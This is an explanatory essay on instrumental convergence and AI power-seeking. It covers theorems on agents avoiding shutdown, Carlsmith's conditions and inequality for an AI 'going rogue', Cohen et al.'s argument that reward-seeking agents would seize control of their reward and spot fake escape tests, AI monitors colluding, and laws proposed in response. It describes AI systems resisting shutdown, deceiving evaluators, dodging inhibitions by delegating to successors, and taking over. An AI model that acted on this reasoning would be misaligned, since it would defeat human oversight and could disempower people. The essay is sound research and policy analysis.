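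In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost stays in a single "game over" state for good, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including those that have nothing to do with the score. The theorem also implies that an agent will tend not to settle permanently in any other single state, such as the exact centre of a room. The agent can still pass through the centre, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

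Turner and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, and that the agent can see all of it and finds the best policy. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also show that optimal agents don't always prefer the more powerful state. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The agent could eventually reach the same end states from the more powerful state, but for most reward functions going there first is a detour.

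### What the preferences are about

Turner later examined agents that value something other than states. A small example shows the same pattern. Suppose a robot controls a lamp for three steps. It can switch itself off at the start, which leaves the lamp dark throughout, or stay on and set the lamp to red or green at each step. We again draw its preferences at random.

| What the robot has preferences about | Possibilities if off | Possibilities if on | Share of preferences that favour staying on |
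|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of colours | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The colours and the robot's own commands | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the robot can value sequences of commands for their own sake. The model has the robot issue a command at each step even when it is off, though the command then has no effect. There are therefore as many possible sequences when the robot is off as when it is on, so it has no general reason to stay on. Over fifty steps, the first and last rows stay the same, while in the middle row only about one preference in a quadrillion favours switching off.

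In the dispute over the word "consequentialist", these figures support the commenters who wanted to count effects during a plan as consequences too. A random ranking of whole sequences of world states favours survival even more strongly than a random ranking of end states does. The tendency to favour survival disappears only when the agent can also care about its own actions, apart from their effects. The history h in U(h) includes actions, so an unrestricted U(h) belongs in the last row. The line between actions and world states is not always clear, though, since a robot that sees its commands on a screen observes them like anything else.

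The last row doesn't show that agents which care about their actions are safe. An agent with random preferences over commands would appear to act at random, and nobody would want one. Developers try to give agents goals with some structure, such as getting crates onto lorries, and a structured goal can favour survival even if a random one doesn't.

### Agents that are not optimal

In 2023 Turner described this later analysis as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it assumes that the agent's goal is its reward function and that the agent pursues that goal perfectly. A trained system's goal, however, can differ from what its training rewarded.

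Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022), had already dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered many ways of making decisions, including optimal choice, random choice and choices learned from experience. Many of these are retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to others. They found that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power.

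The robot in the doorway shows why so little rationality is needed. Suppose a badly built robot heads for the permanent state with the lowest reward. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the lowest reward, so this robot also avoids the off state for 3/4 of reward functions. A robot that picks one of the four at random also avoids the off state 3/4 of the time. The tendency exists because three of the states are rooms and only one is off. It disappears if the robot isn't retargetable, for example if its builders wired it to switch off whatever its rewards are.

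Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár added training to the model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that a trained agent's goal could be any goal compatible with the rewards it received, and that the agent pursues its goal well. Training limits how the agent can value situations it has met but leaves open how it values new ones. They prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on.

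Suppose training has fixed the robot's value for off at 0.9, while the three rooms are new to it and have random values between 0 and 1. A very patient robot switches off if all three rooms are worth less than 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9³, about 73 percent, so training it to like being off has mostly worked. But if the hallway leads to thirty new rooms, the probability falls to 0.9³⁰, about 4 percent. The outcome depends on how many new options the agent finds after training, and on whether its values for them are unrelated to what it learned.

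### An agent with random desires

Gallow starts from the same ignorance about goals but reaches a much weaker conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random degree of desirability to every complete way the world could be. The average is the same for every world, values above and below it are equally likely, and Sia's desire for one world is independent of its desire for any other. Given any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second.

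With three or more acts to choose from, small biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its value is as extreme as that world's. If it might lead to any of a hundred worlds, its value is an average of a hundred random numbers and lies near the middle. The best of several acts usually has an extreme value, so predictable acts are more often the best. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable with a probability of only about 38 percent, and the other two with 33 and 29 percent. Cleverer thinking and new technology may make the future harder to predict, so this bias could even make Sia less likely to pursue them.

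Sia is biased towards preserving its desires, and also towards acts that leave it more choices. Suppose it can take a prize on any one of ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. The best prize is equally likely to come on any day, so the probability that Sia waits on the first day is 9/10. This is the same argument as for the robot and its rooms.

But an agent biased towards keeping its choices open may risk its own survival to do so. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option, because roulette can lead to more choices. A bias towards an option also doesn't make that option probable. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say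 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

A commenter on a draft of the paper proposed a harder case, with a million steps, in which Sia can use early steps to gain technology or resources that make later steps more effective. Gallow replied that one bias would favour plans that begin by gaining power, because they are more numerous, while another would count against them, because they are less predictable. He couldn't say which bias would be stronger.

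The commenter then pointed out that the even odds apply only to pairs of complete plans. One plan might make a million small changes to the world. Another might spend one step on better technology and then make 999,999 changes that are each ten times as large. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan, but almost all the best plans could begin with the technology. The ten prizes show that the commenter is right about the logic, because even odds between whole plans don't rule out a strong tendency in the first step. Sia is equally likely to prefer the first day's prize or the second day's, but waiting on the first day is the better choice nine times out of ten.

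Gallow's assumption that desires for different worlds are unrelated is also unrealistic. An agent that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like one with a thousand and one. Dropping this assumption could strengthen or weaken the case for instrumental convergence, depending on what the agent's desires have in common.

### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the theorems while assuming less about the agent's desires. Each position an agent can reach gives it a choice of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the final outcomes. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in the loose sense that the method of drawing it favours no outcome over another and excludes no pattern of preferences except complete indifference.

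There are several ways to make "a wider range" exact, and they support predictions of different strength:

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | Chooses it more often than not |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| It offers at least as much once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it at least as often as the weaker one |
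| It extends the range in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | Chooses it more often than not |

Survival fits the first row if we simplify a little. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery. A surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has others. Money or energy that helps with every goal comes close to the second row. But Tarsney admits that real choices rarely if ever meet the conditions in the first two rows, because nearly every action rules out some option that another action would have left open.

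He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will do. For example, suppose an agent with four possible outcomes can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Which position more agents prefer depends on how many are easy to please, and we can't work that out if we know nothing about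 their goals.

The prediction is more reliable when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about with certainty any outcome it likes. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether an agent should try for it depends on the risk of failure and on how well the agent could do without it.

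For this reason Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be little help in predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for total control and pursuing power has significant downsides. It is much more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of taking over. He adds that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, so the exact size of the tendency matters less than it might seem.

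One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends order a pizza together and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, because each can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. None of the theorems establishes how often an agent seeking power would disempower people.

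### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner's theorems as an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that wants to save whales may keep its options open without wanting to rule anyone. Resistance to shutdown would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but we would need a separate reason to think the agent would seek that much power.

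Another objection replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has thirty rooms and the hallway still leads to three, the very patient robot enters Dreamland for 30/33, or about 91 percent, of reward functions. If we take this result seriously, we can make AI safe by building a large enough Dreamland. If we reply that an intelligent agent would see no important difference between counting sheep in one room and in another, we concede that counting states is not a good guide to what agents prefer.

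The second answer seems right for an agent with goals about the outside world. A choice of thirty rooms gives it no more influence than a single room if the choice doesn't affect the world outside. Tarsney's approach allows for this, because it counts the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about, and we can leave the sheep out of those outcomes. But then we have to know which differences an agent cares about before we can say how many options it has. Thorstad is right to that extent, because the theorems can't predict behaviour without some assumption about goals.

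The last objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber. If we add blackmail and murder as options, only a quarter of the possible rearrangements put helping first, but this doesn't make the person more likely to turn to crime. Upbringing and character made the decent values likely from the start. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an intelligent AI with imperfect but reasonable training wouldn't need much luck to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

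Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions, but they think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramár go further by modelling an agent whose values are shaped by training and are random only for unfamiliar situations. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies usually also avoids crimes they have never considered before. If trained AI systems extend what they learn in the same way, most of the rearrangements that the theorems count will never occur. But if their values for new options are closer to arbitrary, the counting argument applies to exactly the situations where they could first gain a lot of power.

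## Which agents are treated as the dangerous kind, and when would they seek power?

A particular AI system's behavior also depends on how it makes decisions and what other goals it has, so counting goals isn't enough to predict it. Safety researchers have therefore tried to list the features that would lead a system to seek power for the reasons instrumental convergence describes. A spam filter has none of these features, a chatbot may have some, and an agent that could run a company for five years would probably have nearly all.

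In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that consequentialist preferences lead to "both power and danger". They lead to power because the best way to get something ambitious done is to want it to end up done, and to danger because of instrumental convergence. When the sales-only agent in the coffee-machine firm compares plans, it finds both the discount for customers who have stopped buying and the lie about a rival's machines. Making the agent worse at comparing plans would reduce the danger, but it might then miss the discount too.

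### Chatbots, narrow tools and misuse

In 2025, Byrnes worried much less about chatbots than about agents built only by reinforcement learning. Such an agent acts skilfully because its actions are part of a plan it wants to carry out, whereas he thinks a chatbot's skill comes mostly from imitating people.

He illustrates this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. Before any training, a language model's chance of producing the proof might be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Imitating human text raises the chance to 0.1 percent, training on people's ratings raises it to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30 percent. Imitation multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later training multiplies it by 300. By this measure, imitation contributes nearly all of the improvement, although the later training makes the model useful to a mathematician.

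Whether a system learned by copying human writing or entirely from rewards matters for safety. Kindness in human writing is rarely the first step of a secret plot, so a system that copies the writing mostly copies kindness that lasts. An agent that learned everything from rewards is kind when kindness serves its interests, and Byrnes warns against assuming that it will also be kind when kindness doesn't. If cooperating serves an agent's interests in 95 percent of situations, that gives it no reason to cooperate in the other 5 percent.

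Chatbots can also move towards the more dangerous kind. When they are trained on people's ratings, lasting kindness earns the same ratings as kindness that would end at the first good opportunity. Training on checkable results then rewards whatever succeeds, which can include cheating. Byrnes therefore thinks developers should worry more as they train more on checkable results. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he expects any shift between the two kinds of system to be gradual, and many safety techniques to carry over.

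Narrow tools are easier to distinguish from the dangerous kind of agent. A program that searches code for security holes can miss one, and the mistake may do harm, but the program has no goal that would lead it to resist correction. In misuse, such as a criminal using AI to plan a cyberattack, the harmful aim is a person's. Misuse differs from the worry that consequentialist agents might stop obeying, because a perfectly obedient system would make misuse worse.

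### What an agent needs in order to go rogue

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out six conditions for an AI to go rogue, by which he means trying to gain and keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Four are about how the AI makes decisions, and two are about what it wants.

First, the AI must be able to plan, which means searching for ways to bring about an outcome, choosing one and carrying it out. The AI must also use planning to decide what to do. A language model can write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects, just as a person who is good at planning often acts out of habit.

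The AI must also be coherent enough to follow through on its plans. An AI that dropped a plan for seizing power after two days would not meet this condition, just as people often don't when they resolve to go to the gym every day and soon stop going.

Finally, the AI has to consider a plan that involves going rogue. It may fail to do so because it has no inclination to, just as most employees never think of embezzling from their company and would reject the idea if they did. It may also overlook a plan it would have been willing to carry out, as a burglar without a conscience might overlook an elderly neighbour's flat that would be easy to rob. Carlsmith worries about relying on this second kind of failure, because our safety would depend on a superintelligent AI repeatedly making what is, by its own standards, a mistake.

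The AI must be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, so a mixed consequentialist agent can meet this condition. The outcome doesn't have to be a final goal. For example, an AI might want only to act as an imaginary judge would approve. If the judge would approve of its curing a disease, the AI has an outcome to pursue, and power may help it do so.

The AI's time horizon must also be long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into other computers for extra processing power, but it doesn't have time. The faster an agent works, the shorter the horizon it needs. Carlsmith generally has in mind agents that plan more than a month ahead. He adds that an AI may end up with a longer horizon than its developers intended, for example if it learns a notion of harmlessness that includes preventing harm in the distant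 future.

These conditions leave out an AI that comes to value power for its own sake, perhaps because power kept helping it earn rewards in training. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility, but predicting it requires specific claims about how training shapes motives, and the argument from instrumental convergence is meant to hold without such claims.

Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet most of the six conditions, because a good assistant or employee would meet them. He also thinks systems that don't meet them could do much useful intellectual work. Many tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that plans over an unlimited future.

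### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes writing a similar boundary into law. The proposal concerns long-term planning agents, defined as algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer one plan to another when they expect the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

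This category covers more than pure consequentialist agents, since the given goal could concern what happens along the way. It also includes harmless agents. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024 that in theory some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent". He said nobody has a solid understanding of which ones those are or how to make them.

The main example is a reinforcement learning agent that plans far ahead. Cohen and colleagues argue that if people give an advanced AI the objective of maximising its reward and may at some point withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to end their control over the reward. Suppose the managers of the coffee-machine firm score the sales agent between 0 and 1 every day. Honest work earns it 0.7 on average, but if it controlled the scoring it could give itself 1. Taking control would gain it 3 points over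 ten days and 300 over a thousand. If the attempt would lose it 30 points on average, counting the effort and the risk that the managers stop it, the attempt is worthwhile only when the agent plans more than a hundred days ahead.

Having taken control, Cohen adds, the agent would keep spending energy to make an interruption less likely, much like the agent with a fortress around its button. An earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gives this argument in a more careful form. As Cohen summarised it on the podcast, the paper assumes that:

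- the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world;
- it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs;
- it can't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would bring it high reward;
- it can experiment with such tampering without great cost;
- some course of action open to it would probably let it take over.

The paper concludes from these assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably escape human control, take over our infrastructure and, as a side effect, probably cause human extinction.

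The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. Cohen grants that it is less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that fed them any experience they liked. It may also fail for trained AI, because an agent's goal can differ from what its training rewarded. A sales agent that came to care about sales would gain nothing by changing its scores. Cohen and colleagues answer part of this objection by saying that long-term planning agents in general, not only those trained by reinforcement, have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. An agent that wants sales has that incentive because staying in operation helps it make them, so the argument then relies on instrumental convergence.

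### Why tests may miss the danger

A developer can't safely test whether an agent would escape by giving it a real chance, because it might succeed. The developer could instead fake the chance, for example by letting the agent act in a simulated network that it believes is real. Cohen expects this to work until an agent realizes the chance is fake. An agent that knows it is being tested, and that it will be deployed only if it passes, has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

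The failure could also come without warning. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that fake escape routes expose dangerous agents, but all the evidence would come from agents that couldn't recognise the trick. Cohen thinks we could learn nothing from it about the first agents that can. That may be too strong, since tests on weaker agents could still show what kinds of goals a training method tends to produce. But if an agent can spot a test, passing it is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

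Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their article also calls for mandatory reporting. On the podcast, Cohen suggested deciding which agents are "sufficiently capable" by listing dangerous abilities and estimating how much computation it takes to train an agent that has them. Agents trained with less computation would be exempt. Systems that purely imitate people would also be exempt, because he expects even a very good imitator to act no more competently than the people it copies. Governments could relax the rules as researchers learned to tell safe agents from dangerous ones.

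The exemption for imitators is hard to apply to chatbots, which Cohen called an "unholy hybrid" because they get their strength from imitating human text but have also had some reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to decide how much reinforcement learning makes an imitator count as a planner. Cohen accepts that a rule written now would catch some harmless systems, but argues that waiting for a more exact one is too risky.

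### What lawmakers have taken up

No law in the United States bars long-term planning agents. When Cohen gave the interview, California was considering SB 1047, a bill about AI systems that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Cohen said the bill wasn't really about losing control of AI, and the governor vetoed it later that month. SB 53, a 2025 California law, counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with such risks but doesn't prohibit any type of agent.

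Existing rules often identify risky systems by the amount of computation involved, according to *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Computation is a poor guide to a system's goals, since the same amount could train an imitator or a long-term planner.

The bill in Congress closest to the *Science* proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

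In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI systems capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". These systems are close to the agents that Cohen and colleagues describe. A long-term planning agent with that ability would fall under the ban.

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders's office also mentioned systems that can subvert shutdown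 commands.

These are all abilities, and none of them depends on a system's goals or how far ahead it plans. The bill would therefore cover an obedient tool that was good at AI research, but not an agent that pursued a company's growth over five years and had none of these abilities. A regulator might try to stretch the broad phrase "could lead to" to cover long-term planning, but it is unclear whether planning alone would count. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw leading AI models already in use, because the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. The *Science* proposal is narrower, at least in intention, because it would count a dangerous ability only in a system designed to pursue long-term goals.

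### From useful to pursued

Carlsmith's best-known argument about these agents has six premises. An early version appears in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and Thorstad restates it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
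4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

"Powerful" here means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities can be multiplied. If each premise were 80 percent likely, the conclusion would be about 26 percent likely.

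Some critics of the argument doubt that such agents are feasible by 2070, and others deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth premises because both rely on instrumental convergence. The third relies on the claim that useful goals for which power has no value are hard to find, and the fourth on the claim that power is useful for many goals.

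He separates three claims that writers on the subject often treat as one. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on the third claim, but most defences of instrumental convergence establish at most the first.

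Thorstad illustrates the gap with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Nearly everyone pursues money to some degree, but few people seek great power in ways that seriously harm others. Fewer still want to rule the world, partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

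The example works because Thorstad has several goals, some of which count against robbery. A mixed consequentialist agent could be similar. The sales-only agent has no other goals to count against robbery, so it would rob the bank if the money raised sales and it expected to get away with it. How much the bank example reassures us therefore depends on what AI agents will care about besides the goal that makes power useful.

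### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

Some writers argue that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that these agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument requires much worse misalignment, and he describes two forms it could take. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh that harm.

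The second possibility depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an AI values each paperclip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus a billion. It leaves people alone if taking over would gain it ten million extra paperclips, but takes over if the gain would be a trillion, which outweighs the harm a thousand times over. Its values are the same in both cases, so good behaviour while its options are limited doesn't prove that it gives people enough weight.

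There are two common explanations of how such an AI might arise. One is that developers reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a much more capable system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. The other explanation is that an agent learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in other settings. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and it kept collecting them and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

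Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts they will become catastrophic. The examples come from simple systems, and he expects broader training to narrow the range of mistakes, as experience does in people. Language models also understand instructions far better than the agents in these examples did. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, explaining that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

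GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model can identify what people want, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. Understanding an instruction is different from caring about it, and Byrnes emphasises that a callous person can understand others' wishes very well. He still worries about agents that follow their objective too literally. A language model gets much of its common sense about instructions from imitating people. In the agents Byrnes expects, a reward function written in code would shape what the agent wants, whatever the programmers meant by it. Thorstad's reply is therefore more convincing for systems that mostly imitate people than for agents trained mainly on results. He also claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, which leaves open the possibility that an agent whose motives nobody can check could be dangerous.

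### When going rogue pays

Carlsmith now also thinks that writers on AI risk, himself included, have been too vague about this step. He thinks they need to compare the AI's best plan for going rogue with its best alternative, taking into account everything the AI cares about, rather than only show that some part of its motivation favours seeking power.

He uses four terms for this comparison. Satisfaction is how much the AI likes its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. Ambition is how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the company's payment system, with an even chance of success. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition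 is how much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend abroad under a false name. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion is mostly her desire not to be caught by the police.

If p is the probability of success, a simple version of the comparison is that the agent goes rogue when

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

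This is a simplification, because Carlsmith gives no formula. He assumes only that an AI gives more weight to outcomes it considers more likely, not that it calculates exact averages or has a consistent utility function. The four terms may also affect one another. For example, an AI might object to a plan because it would be greedy in the circumstances, which depends on more than one term.

Suppose an agent has a satisfaction of 60 and a failure aversion of 50. It thinks an attempt to take over has a 10 percent chance of success, and the only promising route involves deception, to which its inhibition is 20. Going rogue is then better only if

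0.1 × (ambition − 20) − 0.9 × 50 > 60

This requires an ambition above 1,070, so the agent must value power almost eighteen times as much as its ordinary work. Many goals would make power somewhat useful to this agent, but far fewer would make it that useful.

Now suppose the agent is much more capable and has a 99 percent chance of success. It also has many routes to power, so it can choose one it hardly minds, with an inhibition of 1. An ambition of just over 62 is now enough. The table shows this case, the first one and two variations, all with satisfaction at 60.

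| The agent's situation | Chance of success | Inhibition | Failure aversion | Ambition needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to fail | 10% | 20 | 50 | above 1,070 |
| Almost sure to succeed, many routes | 99% | 1 | 50 | above 62.1 |
| Almost sure to succeed, one route it hates | 99% | 100 | 50 | above 161.1 |
| Almost sure to succeed, many routes, dreads failure | 99% | 1 | 5,000 | above 112.1 |

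As the chance of success approaches 100 percent and inhibition approaches zero, the condition reduces to ambition exceeding satisfaction. Carlsmith concludes that only a very weak form of instrumental convergence is then needed, because power has to serve the agent's goals only slightly better than the best alternative does. Bostrom's agent that wants to be extra sure of its paperclip count would satisfy this condition. Tarsney's result about nearly absolute power is consistent with this conclusion.

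But weak convergence is still required. An agent that wants only a stick of gum, and can buy one, gains nothing from ruling the world. If an agent finds ruling the world unappealing, as Thorstad says most people do, its ambition is below its satisfaction and it won't seek power even if success is certain. In the many-routes case, an agent has no reason to fear failure and little reason to object to the method, but it may still object to holding the power.

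### Can an agent find a way round its scruples?

The second row lists inhibition as low on the assumption that an agent with many options can find one its inhibitions allow. For example, a clever AI with a firm rule against lying might mislead people in a way that doesn't match its own idea of a lie. Carlsmith takes this seriously but thinks it may be less of a problem in practice. If developers could reliably instil whatever inhibitions they chose, which is the difficult part, they could add rules against manipulation, hacking, doing anything people would object to at the time, and taking over at all, leaving the AI few routes to power.

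Byrnes objects to the picture of an AI that follows rules grudgingly while looking for loopholes, arguing that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that a preference about one's own actions can still leave loopholes. For example, a person who is disgusted by picking up insects may happily get someone else to do it. Similarly, an AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive has a strong reason to give its successor that goal.

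Byrnes suggested that people also have a sense of responsibility that covers such cases, since someone who builds a robot to kill a friend has still been a bad friend. He wasn't sure this idea would hold up under a superintelligent AI's scrutiny. In terms of the inequality, an inhibition keeps a large penalty on every route only if it covers everything the agent brings about, because an agent that can delegate can easily avoid an inhibition that covers only its own acts.

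### How likely is an easy takeover?

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith notes that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes a single superintelligent agent with such a lead, and often with a lead so large that it could take over easily by many routes. Without that assumption, we need to look more closely at an agent's options and motives before concluding that it will take power because power would be useful to it.

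He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI capabilities were rising extremely fast. But he doesn't think it is obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved computer security and might be monitoring the new agent, and rival companies would have strong systems of their own.

Depending on other AI systems for protection creates a different danger, because they might go rogue too. They could cooperate, for instance if an AI monitor deliberately approves another AI's bad behaviour. They could also go rogue separately, as when people turn to one company's AI to help stop another's and it abandons them too. Both cases require more to go wrong than a takeover by a single agent, because several systems have to be misaligned and either be able and willing to cooperate or go rogue too close together for people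 to deal with them one at a time. Copies of one model are likely to share any misalignment, while models trained by different companies using different methods are less likely to.

The inequality also suggests that developers can rely partly on an AI's motives and partly on restraints. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies reduce by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. Better security lowers the chance that an AI's rogue plan would succeed, and training can strengthen the AI's inhibitions or make it more content with its ordinary work. Together, these measures could keep an agent's best rogue plan worse than its best alternative even if neither its motives nor the security were perfect.

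Still, Carlsmith expects AI development to lead by default to what he calls a global vulnerability condition, in which people keep control only if their restrictions on powerful AI systems work or the systems choose not to seek power when they have a real chance of getting it. He thinks developers may well avoid building a single agent that could easily take over on its own. He expects avoiding every form of this vulnerability to be much harder, because restraining a superintelligent agent would probably take about as much intelligence as the agent has, and much of that would have to come from other AI systems.

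## Does high capability require goals about the future?

The danger would be much smaller if developers could build very capable AI that doesn't care how the world ends up. Several arguments suggest that they can't, based variously on what an agent must do to avoid wasting its own resources, where an AI's abilities come from, competition, or training. Byrnes partly agrees. He strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences over future states, but thinks it could have other preferences as well.

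### Paying to go in circles

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will act against its own interests. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

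This is a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy does strictly better. The diner could have kept the first slice and the penny. If we try to give the toppings utilities, we need

U(onion) > U(pineapple) > U(mushroom) > U(onion)

and no numbers satisfy this, because onion would have to be better than itself. A diner with a consistent ranking would never pay to go round in a circle, whatever the ranking was.

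Similar reasoning leads from rankings to exact values. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible, but he spends $1 million on a liver transplant for one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. If he bought the machine instead of the transplant, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. Once he can't save more lives by moving money in this way, his choices look roughly as if he put one consistent price on a life, even if he would never name a figure.

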